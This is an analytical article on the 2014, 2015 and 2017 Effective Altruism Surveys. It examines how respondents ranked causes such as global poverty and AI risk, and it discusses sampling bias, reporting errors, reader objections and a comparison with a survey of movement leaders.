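# The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey: how respondents ranked causes, and where AI risk stood

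## The survey and what its 2014 and 2015 waves found

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most, using evidence and reasoning. Some give a fixed part of their income to charity, and others choose a career for the good they expect it to do. Money and working hours are limited, so members often argue about which cause areas, the broad problems or fields such as global poverty or animal welfare, should get them. They argue about facts, such as how cheaply a charity can prevent malaria or whether anyone knows a reliable way to make a future technology safer, and about values, such as how much weight to give to animals or to people not yet born. Members call research that compares causes "cause prioritization", and some regard it as a cause in its own right.

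AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, is on the list mostly because of concern for the long-run future. A reader commenting on Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?* (2017) made the usual argument that AI will affect nearly every aspect of that future, so anyone who wants the future to go well should care about AI to some extent. Some members are concerned about AI for reasons that don't depend on distant generations. Another reader, commenting on Pedersen and Moss (2025), *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization*, observed that many people in the movement expect the danger within ten years and think this is reason enough to worry. Pedersen and Moss found, though, that respondents who put the very long-term future first tended to rate AI risk higher.

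### Who ran the survey and whom it reached

The volunteer group .impact and the fundraising charity Charity Science ran the first survey of the movement, which they announced on 2 May 2014, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. A second wave followed in November 2015 and a third in spring 2017. On 30 May 2017, during the third wave, .impact renamed itself Rethink Charity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, now conducts the survey, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, an entry on the movement's online forum. David Moss worked on the analysis of both the 2014 and 2024 waves.

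Every wave of the survey has used a convenience sample, made up of people whom the organisers could reach and who chose to answer. The movement has no general membership roll from which to draw a random sample, and Hurford, Reese and colleagues point out in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that it is hard to know who belongs to it without asking them first. Because the respondents were not drawn at random from a known population, with each member having a known chance of selection, a statistician has no reliable way to say how far the results are likely to be from the truth.

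Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback on the 2014 report, explained his objection to its sampling in a comment on the forum post of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. He gave the example of a survey of Oxford's Christians that relies on churches to spread the word. The Catholic priest promises to mention it after his sermon, the Anglican vicar's secretary will put it in the next newsletter, and the evangelical pastor declines. The results would make Oxford's Christians look overwhelmingly Catholic, with Catholic views on abortion. A larger sample would not reduce this error, because it comes from who hears about the survey.

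Something like this could have happened in 2014. The team posted the survey in most EA groups on Facebook and on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning whose users have long discussed dangers from AI. It also went to several mailing lists, including one of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends mainly ones that fight poverty, did not distribute it. Of the 813 people in the final sample, 288 came through the LessWrong link, 165 through the EA Facebook group and 121 through personal contact with the team. Among those who came through LessWrong, 45.5% supported work on existential risk (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), compared with 33.9% of the personal contacts. Hurford and colleagues mark that variation as statistically significant in their table, but write below it that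 LessWrong users were not significantly more likely to endorse the cause.

### 2014: a yes or no for each cause

In the first wave, 2,408 visitors opened the survey page, and 1,146 of them answered whether the description "effective altruist" fitted them, "however loosely". The analysis covers only the 813 who said yes, the self-identified EAs. The test was generous enough that eleven people passed it while also saying that they had never heard of effective altruism. Hurford and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists in the world. On that estimate, the survey reached between two fifths and four fifths of them, although Todd may have had a stricter definition in mind.

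The team then listed ten causes and asked respondents whether they supported each one. Respondents could say yes to as many as they liked.

| Cause | Yes answers | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritization | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Existential risk other than AI | 301 | 37% |
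| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Far future, apart from existential risk | 233 | 29% |

Metacharity, called meta causes in later waves, is work that builds or supports the movement instead of helping beneficiaries directly. AI risk came fifth, under the label "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)".

The yes answers add up to 3,527, or more than four causes per person. A yes to AI risk therefore shows that someone thought the cause worth supporting, but not whether they would put it ahead of the three or four others they had probably ticked. These broad answers may have accurately reflected how people thought. In *What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (2015), a forum post from the month the results came out, a member guessed that people who feel both hope and scepticism about several causes might be a plurality of the movement, and that statistics might not capture them.

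The gap between poverty and AI risk was wider in donations than in stated support. Work on AI risk had 332 supporters, more than half as many as poverty, but 77 respondents had donated to MIRI in 2013. That was little more than a third of the 211 who had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation, the most popular poverty charity and one of those GiveWell recommended. The comparison is rough, since people can support a cause without giving to one particular organisation, and many respondents were students.

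Hurford and colleagues had expected a roughly even split among four cause areas, based on an earlier essay, *The Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, which divided the movement into poverty, metacharity, the far future (including AI and other existential risks) and animals. Among the survey's individual options, poverty was well ahead. But the essay's areas were broader than those options, so the team recounted, combining rationality and cause prioritization with metacharity and counting everyone who had said yes to at least one of the three. This combined area had 616 supporters, which moved poverty, with 579, to second place. AI risk, other existential risks and the far future together had 441 supporters and came third. Animals stayed at 296.

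Both rankings used the same answers. The three metacharity options received 1,178 yes answers in total, but many people chose more than one, so the number of supporters was only about half that. Overlap was just as heavy in the far-future group, where 441 people gave 866 yes answers. All but 109 of those people had ticked AI risk. Counting people by group also favours areas that the questionnaire divides into more options, because a respondent has three chances to enter a group with three options but had only one chance to enter the poverty group.

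Metacharity's new first place may also have depended on a mislabelled option. A reader who went through the raw data noticed that the option reported as "rationality" had read "Improving rationality or science" on the questionnaire. That reader strongly favoured better science, through open data for example, but was fairly indifferent to the training in clear thinking that the report meant. Hurford agreed that the label was a mistake. Metacharity led poverty by only 37 people, and 194 of its 616 supporters had not ticked metacharity itself. If 38 of those 194 were counted solely because they wanted better science, removing them would put poverty first again.

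Readers also disputed whether the two rankings deserved equal standing. One compared the exercise to offering "Anglican" and "Catholic" as separate survey answers, citing a scholar's list of four great religions, and then announcing that Hinduism is the largest of the four. The reader argued that anyone who adopts the four-part scheme has to add up the Christians first. Hurford replied that the grouping was a matter of opinion and that he had wanted to show more than one interpretation. The reader seems right that only the grouped count shows how the essay's four areas compare. It is less clear whether the grouping itself is sound. Another commenter doubted that rationality belongs under metacharity as clearly as Anglicans belong under Christianity. The defence was that all this work aims to increase the number of altruists, their abilities or the quality of their projects, but that definition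 is so broad that it could cover many other kinds of work.

### 2015: a scale of priorities

The second wave was almost three times as large. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Cundy, 2016) reported 2,904 sincere responses, 2,352 of them from self-identified EAs. This time the team first posted the survey in the EA Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share the link, and opened it to other channels later. The team therefore knew where the early respondents came from and, according to the report, used their answers as a benchmark for the groups that followed. Because these respondents were also volunteers, the benchmark could show whether the recruiting channels differed but could not represent the movement as a whole.

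The larger change was in the question about causes. Respondents now rated each cause on a five-step scale, which later waves kept. Moss and Schmiess, in *EA Survey 2020: Cause Prioritization*, give the steps as follows:

1. the cause should get no resources;
2. it is not a priority but should get some;
3. it deserves significant resources, though less than the top priorities;
4. it should be a near-top priority;
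5. it should be the top priority.

Poverty was the top priority for 37% of the self-identified EAs. Cause prioritization came second with 9.4%, and AI risk ranked lower.

The scale also measured opposition for the first time. *EA Survey 2017 Series: Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reports that about 16% of earlier respondents wanted no resources to go to AI, and credits the figure to "the 2014 and 2015 survey". The figure must come from 2015, because the 2014 survey didn't offer that answer. So at the end of 2015, respondents who would have spent nothing on AI risk clearly outnumbered those who put it first.

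Cundy gives the 37% and the 9.4% as shares of the "EAs sampled", which would be about 870 and 220 people out of 2,352. For some other questions, he gives shares of only those who answered. For example, 436 people made up 37% of the answers to a question about feeling not "EA enough", so only about 1,180 people answered it. If the cause percentages do use the full sample, they are lower than they would be if they left out people who skipped the question. This would not change the order of the causes, but a later wave that counted only actual answers would show higher percentages even if opinions had not changed.

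### What the new question does to comparisons

The 2014 figures count everyone who supported a cause at all, while the 2015 figures count only those who ranked it at the very top. The drops from 71% to 37% for poverty and from 41% to less than 10% for AI risk are therefore not evidence that support fell.

The 2014 and 2015 answers also can't be converted into each other. Someone who in 2015 thought AI risk deserved significant resources, but fewer than the top priorities, might well have ticked it in 2014, or might have ticked only the causes they cared about most. The 2014 answers don't separate people with this view from the rest. Rejections are no easier to compare. In 2014, 481 of the 813 respondents (59%) did not tick AI risk, while about 16% rejected it outright a year and a half later. Most of the 59% may have preferred other causes, and some may have skipped the question.

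Even the order of the causes is only partly comparable. Poverty came first among the single options both times, which is some evidence that it really led, since the two questions were so different. Second place went to metacharity in 2014 and to cause prioritization in 2015, but that could easily happen without anyone changing their mind. Many people approve of work that supports the movement but few put it first, so it ranks higher when respondents can tick several boxes than when only top ratings count. The list of causes also changed, with a single "non-AI far future" option replacing the 2014 options for other existential risks and for the far future.

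The mix of respondents also changed between the two waves. LessWrong had introduced 31% of the 2014 respondents to effective altruism, compared with 20% in 2015. In 2014, the respondents who came through LessWrong were the most supportive of work on existential risk, so their smaller share in 2015 could have lowered support for AI risk even if the question's wording had stayed the same.

The 2015 wave was the first to have respondents rate causes on the five-step scale, and Rethink Priorities now starts its charts of cause ratings with that year. Pedersen and Moss call it the first EA Survey, although there was also a 2014 wave. The 2017 team used the same scale, so they could compare the two waves and track 184 people who had answered both.

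## How the 2017 survey ranked causes

The third wave ran from 19 April to 16 June 2017. The volunteers contacted more than 300 people and groups, who either posted the survey themselves or had to give permission before a team member could post it (McGeoch and Hurford, 2017). The team encouraged everyone who had the survey to share it, and gave each channel its own link to see where respondents came from. It later put the anonymised answers and the analysis code online.

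The analysis again covers only self-identified EAs. On the 2017 form, respondents were told to count themselves as EAs if they broadly agreed with the movement's core ideas, even if they didn't like to call themselves that. In the comments on Gertsch's (2017) demographics post in the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, the team put the number of self-identified EAs at 1,837, compared with 2,352 in 2015. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* gives a slightly different 2017 total of 1,853.

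Respondents came through quite different channels in 2017 than in 2014. LessWrong's link had brought in 35% of the first wave's respondents, but McGeoch and Hurford attribute only 19 of 856 (2.2%) to it in 2017. The main routes now included Facebook, local groups and Slate Star Codex, a blog that shared many readers with LessWrong. One reader thought Slate Star Codex was overrepresented, and Hurford was inclined to agree, although he had no way to check. This could have affected the ranking, since people who came through different channels again favoured different causes. McGeoch and Hurford could also draw on a separate survey of 5,500 of the blog's readers from two months earlier. The effective altruists in that survey resembled those in the EA Survey on many demographic measures. This suggests that the EA Survey reached a fairly typical group of the blog's effective altruists, but it doesn't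 show what share of the movement they make up.

### How many people rated the causes

At most 1,283 of the 1,837 respondents could have rated causes. The other 554 used a shorter "donations only" form that the team had made for people who had taken an earlier wave, according to a comment on the second demographics post (Gertsch and Barnett, 2017) in *EA Survey 2017 Series*. In the public data, their entries contain only income and donations.

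A reader of that post pointed out that people who chose the short form had probably been in the movement longer than other respondents. Their absence may have slightly lowered support for AI risk as a cause, because Hurford and Barnett found it more popular among veterans than newcomers.

### The ranking by top priority

The full form asked respondents to rate nine causes on the five-step scale from 2015. McCormick gives figures for the leading causes in the text and shows the rest in a chart.

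| Cause | "Top priority" ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 601 | nearly 41% |
| Cause prioritization | about 280 | about 19% |
| AI risk | 237 | about 16% |
| Non-AI far future | 150 | about 10% |
| Animal welfare, environmentalism, politics, rationality and meta causes, all together | about 200 | about 14% |

The counts of 601, 237 and 150 come from the team. The other two are estimates from the percentages, and the last row assumes that the shares add up to 100%.

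McCormick's percentages can't be shares of respondents, although McCormick presents them that way. If 601 people were 41% of those who answered, about 1,470 people must have answered, almost 200 more than saw the question. Most likely, about 1,470 is the number of "top priority" ratings, because some people gave that rating to more than one cause. In the 2018 wave, Rethink Priorities found that 403 of 2,455 respondents (16%) chose several top priorities even though the form explicitly asked for only one.

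The figures for top and near-top ratings combined are also consistent only if McCormick's are shares of ratings and Gertsch and Barnett's are shares of people. McCormick gives poverty about 41% at "top" and about 14% at "near-top", or about 55% in total. But in every group that Gertsch and Barnett compare, between 72% and 78% of people rated poverty top or near-top.

The published percentages therefore understate the share of people who rated each cause a top priority. If all 1,283 people who saw the full form answered the question, 47% rated poverty a top priority, 18% AI risk and 12% the non-AI far future. If some skipped it, the true shares are higher. Either way, the order of the causes stays the same, and poverty has about two and a half times as many top-priority ratings as AI risk.

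### Top or near-top

Many respondents thought well of several causes, and a count of top ratings leaves out most of that support. For each of five causes, Gertsch and Barnett give the share of people who rated it top or near-top. They report these shares separately for the 682 people who placed themselves on the political left or centre left and the 212 who chose the centre, the right or libertarianism. The last column below is the average of the two groups, weighted by size.

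| Cause | Left | Not left | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| AI risk | 42% | 47% | 43% |
| Animal welfare | 41% | 28% | 38% |
| Environmentalism | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Politics | 28% | 22% | 27% |

McCormick's figures by place, which don't depend on whether people stated their politics, put AI risk slightly higher, at about 45%.

AI risk was much closer to the causes below it on this broader measure. It had more top ratings than the five lowest causes combined, but it led animal welfare by only about five points when near-top ratings are included. Many people who cared a lot about animals or the environment evidently cared more about something else, while AI risk's supporters were more likely to rate it the top priority. If all 1,283 people answered, about 580 rated AI risk top or near-top, and 237 of those, or two in five, called it the top priority.

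Near-top ratings were spread almost evenly across the nine causes. Poverty received about 14% of them, cause prioritization 13% and the non-AI far future 12%, while an even split would have given each cause 11%. Poverty's large lead therefore comes almost entirely from the highest rating on the scale.

Very few respondents thought poverty, cause prioritization or meta causes should get no resources. More thought this about politics, animal welfare, environmentalism and AI risk. About 6% would have given AI risk nothing, down from about 16% in 2015. It was the only one of the three leading causes that a noticeable minority would have left unfunded.

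### Who favoured AI risk

In the San Francisco Bay Area, 62.7% of respondents rated AI risk top or near-top, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But according to Hurford, the Bay Area accounted for only 3.7% of the sample (about 68 people) and 9.6% of those who made AI risk the top priority (about 23). Without them, overall support for AI risk would have been less than one percentage point lower. The region stands out more for its concentration of EA organisations, which McCormick also mentions, than for its share of respondents.

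Poverty and cause prioritization were the two most popular causes in every other place with more than ten respondents, and poverty ranked first more often. Environmentalism came second in Oxford and in Cambridge, England, but was among the lowest causes in New York, Seattle and Berlin. The Bay Area had the largest group, so some of the others must have been very small, and a few people could have changed a city's ranking.

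Age made more difference to the overall result, because it divides the whole sample rather than separating one city from the rest. Gertsch and Barnett split respondents at the median age of 27. AI risk was rated top or near-top by 53.1% of the younger group and 37.9% of the older group. The difference for poverty was smaller and in the opposite direction, with 72% of the younger group and 78% of the older group rating it that highly. Poverty therefore still had more support than AI risk among younger respondents.

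Younger respondents favoured AI risk more than older ones, but newcomers favoured it less than veterans, even though newcomers are presumably younger on average. These results could both be true if age and time in the movement have separate effects. Testing this would require comparing people of the same age who joined at different times, which the published percentages don't allow.

The political difference is much weaker evidence. AI risk was supported by 47% of the 212 respondents who were not on the left and 42% of those who were. Two random samples of these sizes, from populations with identical views, would differ by five points or more about one time in five. The differences over animal welfare (13 points) and environmentalism (21 points) are too large to dismiss as chance. The Bay Area also goes against the pattern, since it was the place most favourable to AI risk and also the most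 left-leaning of the large EA cities, with 82.9% of its respondents on the left.

### Animal welfare, gender and diet

About 47% of women rated animal welfare top or near-top, compared with about 35% of men. Of the respondents who stated their gender, 757 were men and 281 were women, so the overall figure of about 38% is closer to the men's figure. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 41%.

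McCormick also reports that about 57% of the people who rated animal welfare this highly were vegetarian or vegan, "much more than the EA rate of ~20%". The 57% is plausible, but the 20% is almost certainly too low. Gertsch and Barnett found that 48.9% of respondents on the left and 29% of the others ate no meat, which is about 44% of the two groups together, or about 395 people. Those 395 are 21% of all 1,837 respondents, so the 20% probably comes from dividing by the whole sample, including the hundreds who took the short form and were never asked what they ate.

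With 44% as the comparison, the link between diet and support for animal welfare remains but looks much weaker. Roughly half of vegetarians and vegans would have rated animal welfare top or near-top, compared with about three in ten meat eaters. The 2017 analysis also grouped vegetarians with vegans, which may have hidden most of the difference. When Rethink Priorities separated them in the next survey, 76.9% of vegans rated animal welfare top or near-top, compared with 43.7% of vegetarians and 19% of meat eaters.

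### Stated priorities and donations

The survey also asked which organisations people had given to in 2015 and 2016. The Against Malaria Foundation received the most money in both years. GiveWell came second with only the fourth-highest number of donors, because its donors gave more each. They gave about $6,100 on average in 2016, compared with about $3,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation. The team counted gifts to GiveWell as cause prioritization, even though GiveWell mainly recommends poverty charities. Organisations working on the far future, of which MIRI was the most popular, received the least money of any cause area.

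This looks much worse for AI risk than third place among nine causes. McCormick cautions that the form listed only two far-future organisations. Someone who had given to a different one would not have appeared in that total.

The amounts also depend heavily on a few people. Thomas (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reports that the 1,019 respondents who gave information about their donations had donated more than $9.8 million in 2016. The median gift was $655. The largest donor gave about $1.93 million, a fifth of the total, so one person's choice of cause could outweigh those of hundreds of others.

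Young people, who were the most favourable to AI risk, had less to give. Of the 2016 donors whose student status Thomas reports, 258 were students and 482 were not. The students were 35% of these donors but gave 3% of the money. A ranking by dollars therefore gives very little weight to many of the people most likely to favour AI risk, whatever they thought of the organisations on the list.

The donors and the people who ranked the causes were also partly different people. As many as 554 of the 1,019 donors could have taken the short form, which had no question about causes. The donations were made before the rankings, too. A reader of Thomas's post calculated from the raw data that 35% of respondents had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017, so their 2015 gifts came before they joined.

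The far future also does badly when donors are counted instead of dollars, a measure that very large gifts don't distort. Among donors, 10.9% of men and only 1.6% of women had given to a far-future organisation, while about half of each group had given to a poverty charity (50.6% of men and 46% of women). The short list of organisations may explain part of the gap between poverty and the far future here too, but it can't easily explain why men were nearly seven times as likely as women to have given to the far future, since both chose from the same list.

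## What readers objected to, and which objections hold

### The wrong chart

McCormick's post on causes drew 42 comments on the movement's forum. One reader noticed that the vertical axis of a chart did not start at zero. This exaggerates differences. On an axis that starts at 400, for example, a bar for 600 people looks twice as tall as a bar for 500. The team agreed that the chart was misleading and replaced the charts on 2 September 2017, the day after publication. In his haste, Hurford put the chart of near-top ratings where the chart of top ratings belonged, and it stayed there until 5 September.

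The post's text and its first chart originally disagreed. A reader pointed out that the text listed poverty at 41% and cause prioritization at 19%, while the chart seemed to show about 600 people for poverty and 500 for cause prioritization. By her reading, the chart showed about 800 for AI risk and the non-AI far future combined. She thought it was at least as reasonable to combine these two as to separate them, because the poverty option already combined work on health, education and incomes. On that count, most effective altruists would put the long-run future first.

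Hurford replied that the chart was wrong. The correct figures were 237 top ratings for AI risk and 150 for the non-AI far future, a total of 387, compared with 601 for poverty. The reader then accepted the post's emphasis on poverty.

She had also wondered whether people could choose more than one cause, which matters for the corrected figures too. Anyone who gave both long-run options the top rating counts twice among the 387, so the actual number of people could be anywhere from 237 to 387, and poverty is ahead even at 387.

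### One option for poverty, two for the long-run future

The correction settled the count, but not whether the survey's options were well chosen. Combining options moved poverty from first place to second in 2014, but doesn't in 2017. For AI risk and the non-AI far future together to match poverty, the non-AI far future would have needed 364 top ratings instead of 150. Adding the 280 or so for cause prioritization would lift their total above poverty's 601, but those respondents asked for research that compares causes, and their answers don't show that they favoured the long run.

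Adding up the results for two options still doesn't show how people would have rated a single combined option. Someone who rated poverty top and both AI risk and the non-AI far future near-top might have given "the long-term future" the top rating if the form had offered it. When Rethink Charity made respondents choose one broad area in 2019, the long-term future came first with 41%. The 2019 sample was different, so this result doesn't show what the 2017 respondents would have said. It does make the reader's concern about grouping hard to dismiss, even though her figures were wrong. Barnett said the team would consider the grouping for 2018.

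Another commenter thought the list of causes mixed ends with means. They saw poverty, animal welfare, the environment, AI and the non-AI far future as ends, and politics and rationality as means that could serve any of them. Cause prioritization and meta causes could be either. The commenter proposed one question about ends, another about means such as charity or research, and a third about population ethics, namely whether people want to make existing people happy or to maximise the total happiness in the history of the universe. Some respondents might hold the second view and still put poverty first, because they doubt that anyone can do much about existential risks.

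This is a sound objection to inferring respondents' values from the ranking. A top rating for poverty could reflect a moral view about present people or a factual view about what works, and the form gave respondents no way to say which. But the proposed separate question about ends might have left out AI risk altogether. Reducing that risk is hardly an end in itself, since people support it for the sake of those AI might harm, now or later.

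Readers also argued about the term "far future". One preferred "long-term future" because "far future" makes the view sound stranger than it is and suggests indifference to the years in between. A second preferred "existential risk" because factory farm reform and medical advances also affect the long term. A third answered that few people know what "existential risk" means, and that even those who use it often wrongly limit it to extinction. The discussion then moved towards "global catastrophic risk". A better label might have won the non-AI option more than its 150 top ratings, but it would have needed almost two and a half times as many for the combined total to match poverty's. The change would have done little for AI risk, which had its own label.

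A smaller dispute concerned how to classify donations to GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, both of which the team had put under cause prioritization. One reader wanted GiveWell under poverty and Animal Charity Evaluators under animal welfare, because cause prioritization means comparing broad causes, while these two mostly compare charities within a cause. The team replied that evaluators are a different kind of organization from the charities they evaluate, called the choice a judgement call and pointed to the public data. The reader's definition is more natural and matches how the movement uses the term. Adopting it would increase poverty's lead in donations but not change the ranking of causes.

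### The Bay Area as an "outlier"

The reader who had questioned the chart also objected, rightly, to McCormick's original remark about how many EA organisations were in "a locale heavily favoring a cause area outlier". Taken literally, the phrase makes AI risk an outlier among causes, although more than 40% of respondents outside the Bay Area rated it top or near-top. Hurford defended the word "outlier" by saying that the Bay Area was significantly more in favour of AI than everywhere else. The reader answered that this made the region an outlier, not the cause. McCormick agreed, and on 9 September the team fixed the problem by rewording the text to say that the organisations were in an area that "heavily favors AI as a cause area".

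The exchange left a discrepancy in the p-value for the gap between the Bay Area (62.7%) and everywhere else (44.6%). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one by chance if the groups did not really differ. The post gives p = 0.01, while Hurford's comment gives p < 0.00001 for what appears to be the same comparison.

A rough check, which comes from neither the post nor its comments, favours the larger figure. The Bay Area had about 68 respondents, and about 1,200 people elsewhere could have rated causes. If both groups had the same underlying level of support, about 46%, the typical chance difference between them would be

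√(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/68 + 1/1,200)) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 percentage points. The observed gap of 18 points is 2.9 times as large, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. With 60 Bay Area respondents and a standard correction for small samples, it comes to about 0.009. Both are close to the post's 0.01. To get below 0.00001, the gap would have to be 4.4 times the typical chance difference, and that would take about 170 respondents from the Bay Area. Hurford's figure may belong to some other comparison.

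Even the correct p-value supports a weaker claim than the one Hurford made. The test compares the Bay Area with everyone else combined, so it can't show that the region differed from London or Oxford in particular. The team also looked at many places and nine causes, and with that many comparisons a few will reach 0.01 by chance. The Bay Area difference is more likely than most to be real, because people had thought of the region as a centre of support for AI risk for years before the survey.

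### Who answered

One commenter thought it "quite misleading" to give p-values without a warning that the respondents were far from a random sample. The team replied that its methodology post covered this in detail and that it tried to speak only of effective altruists "in our sample". The commenter had not seen that post and suspected the links to it had failed to appear on a phone. A reader of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* had already asked for fewer significance tests and thought the tests had led the team to at least one misleading conclusion.

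McCormick's post does go beyond the sample in places. It treats the fall in opposition to AI spending as support for the assumption that the movement has become more accepting of AI risk, which is a claim about effective altruists in general and needed the warning about the sample beside it. The p-values have a modest use. If someone shuffled the respondents' home towns at random, a gap as large as the Bay Area's 18 points would appear less than once in a hundred tries. The link between place and opinion is therefore probably more than noise among the people who answered, but the test can't show whether it holds among people who never saw the survey.

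Recruitment is the bigger problem. McGeoch and Hurford found that respondents who came through different channels differed in demographics and in "affinity toward causes", but not in income or donations. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many people each channel supplied. In their invented example, a blog has 500 effective altruists, all men, and a Facebook group has 1,000, all women. If 400 of the men and 100 of the women respond, the sample is 80% male, although men are a third of the population.

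Uneven recruitment would overturn poverty's lead over AI risk in the 2017 result only if the survey had reached people who put poverty first at more than two and a half times the rate for people who put AI risk first. For the two long-run options combined, a factor of a little over one and a half would be enough. The response rates in the invented example differ by a factor of eight, but each channel there contains only one kind of person. Real channels contain supporters of every cause, which weakens the effect. Poverty's lead over AI risk alone is probably safe from this objection, but its lead over the two long-run options combined is less secure.

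Readers mainly suspected that the survey had drawn too heavily on readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. In a summary of written comments for the 2017 series, Lee says that the "vast majority" of respondents heard of the survey through the blog. This probably describes only the people who left comments, since the tracked links also brought in many respondents from elsewhere. In the same series, Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford put the share from Facebook alone at almost 18%, but they concede that the survey may have over-sampled the blog's readers.

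Differences in publicity could easily have caused this. A commenter from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, wrote that it had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. The commenter thought heavier promotion could have more than doubled the number of responses and raised the share that came from people who had found the movement through 80,000 Hours.

Even if Slate Star Codex readers were over-represented, that probably isn't why poverty ranked first. The blog shared many readers with LessWrong, and Rethink Priorities found in 2018 that LessWrong members were more favourable to AI risk than other respondents. If the blog's readers shared that view, poverty's lead would have been larger with fewer of them in the sample. The 2018 survey offers a partial test, because only about 4% of the 3,537 people counted in *EA Survey 2018 Series* came through Slate Star Codex.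 Poverty was again the most popular single cause.

The team compared its respondents with those in Slate Star Codex's reader survey, *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017). The two groups had broadly similar demographics, but the EA Survey's respondents earned slightly less, donated slightly more and included more consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results.

That comparison could not test the ranking of causes, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, didn't ask his readers to rank them. He did ask how concerned they were about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, but someone can be very worried about AI and still think money does more good against malaria. Both surveys also relied on volunteers, so both would miss readers who never fill in questionnaires.

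### Members and leaders

A few months after the EA Survey closed, its ranking was used as evidence in a different argument. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported a survey of 38 people, mostly senior staff at 17 organisations. Most answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland in August 2017, and 86% of those invited took part. In one question, they compared the value of donations to four funds run by members of the movement. The table shows how many respondents thought each fund was the most cost-effective, with votes split when funds tied.

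| Fund | All votes | Votes of researchers who compare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term future | 11.75 | 5.75 |
| EA community | 6.75 | 2.75 |
| Global development | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Animal welfare | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Just over half of the 23 votes went to the long-term future and 12% to global development. The median respondent rated the long-term future and community funds as equally cost-effective, ten times better than the animal welfare fund and twenty times better than the global development fund. Individual estimates of relative cost-effectiveness differed by a factor of 3,000 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

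80,000 Hours contrasted the leaders' views with the EA Survey, where it said 41% of 1,450 people had made poverty their top priority. The 1,450 is probably a count of top ratings, not of people. 80,000 Hours thought donors should still give the leaders' views considerable weight, because many of the leaders were well informed and had been involved for a long time, and most had first favoured poverty or animals and then changed their minds.

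Jacy Reese, who co-authored the 2014 EA Survey report and had also answered the leaders' survey, objected to the leaders' survey's sample in a comment on the 80,000 Hours announcement. By Reese's count, 14 of the 31 respondents with an affiliation worked on meta causes and 12.5 on the far future, compared with 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals, so their preferences were no surprise. The organisers had left out the Against Malaria Foundation and the Good Food Institute but included far-future groups that, in Reese's view, were no more clearly part of the movement. Reese also urged caution because the 2017 ranking suggested that the wider community did not share the leaders' view. Reese personally favoured the far future, but wrote that the results had increased a worry that this preference came partly from groupthink.

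Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours, replied that the article listed every organisation it had surveyed, so readers could judge for themselves. He had looked for groups that helped to found the movement or whose founders or leaders identified strongly with it. He thought the main flaw was that GiveWell, a large organisation focused on poverty, had cast only one vote. Specialists in a single cause had also been more likely to skip the question. He put more trust in the nine researchers whose job was to compare causes, and their answers were much like everyone else's.

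Reese was right about the sample. Nearly nine in ten of the affiliated respondents worked on meta causes or the far future, and choosing such a job is a sign of what someone thinks important. The same problem partly applies to the nine researchers, because people who already find the long-run future compelling may be more likely to take up that research. The question was also narrower than the EA Survey's. It covered only the next donation to a particular fund, and did not separate AI risk from other long-run concerns. The long-term future and community funds also had the same manager, and some respondents may have chosen them because they trusted that person.

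The 2017 ranking is fair evidence against treating the leaders' views as those of the whole movement. It is weak evidence that the leaders are wrong, because a cause's popularity among volunteer respondents is a poor measure of how much good a donation does. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, Benjamin Todd later objected to using the EA Survey to set priorities at all, since anyone may take it. He found that respondents who described themselves as heavily involved in 2019 had priorities close to the leaders': 48% chose longtermist causes, compared with 54% of the leaders' ideal allocation of resources. Nobody can repeat his comparison exactly for 2017, because it used a five-point rating of engagement that the survey team introduced in 2019. The 2017 survey did ask when people had first got involved and whether they belonged to the EA Facebook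 group.

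## How support for AI risk changed from 2015 to today

### The fall in opposition

By McCormick's count, the share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI fell from about 16% in 2015 to about 6% in 2017, roughly a year and a half later. The 2015 survey was the first to offer that answer.

A ten-point drop is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Mostly different people answered the two waves, and the 2017 respondents may have been friendlier to AI work from the start. It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. McCormick's figures for top priorities are shares of all the top ratings given. If the same is true here, AI's share of the rejections could have shrunk because more people were rejecting something else, such as politics.

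### 184 people who answered twice

In October 2017, Hurford and Barnett avoided both problems by comparing the same people's answers from 2015 and 2017. They matched 184 people by hashed email address, a code computed from the address that hides the respondent's identity. For each cause, they counted the people who had moved it into the top two ratings ("top or near-top") and subtracted those who had moved it out. The net shift was +29 for AI risk, +14 for the non-AI far future, −8 for poverty and −13 for politics.

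Hurford and Barnett give the movements behind these totals as percentages of the 184. In people, they come to:

| Rating | Moved up | Moved down | Net | Sign test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, top or near-top | 36 | 7 | +29 | 0.00001 |
| AI risk, top | 24 | 13 | +11 | 0.10 |
| Poverty, top or near-top | 9 | 17 | −8 | 0.17 |
| Poverty, top | 11 | 35 | −24 | 0.0005 |

The last column adds a sign test that is not in their post. The test counts only people who crossed the line. If there had been no overall trend, each of the 43 people who crossed it on AI risk would have been as likely to move down as up, and a split as lopsided as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 tries.

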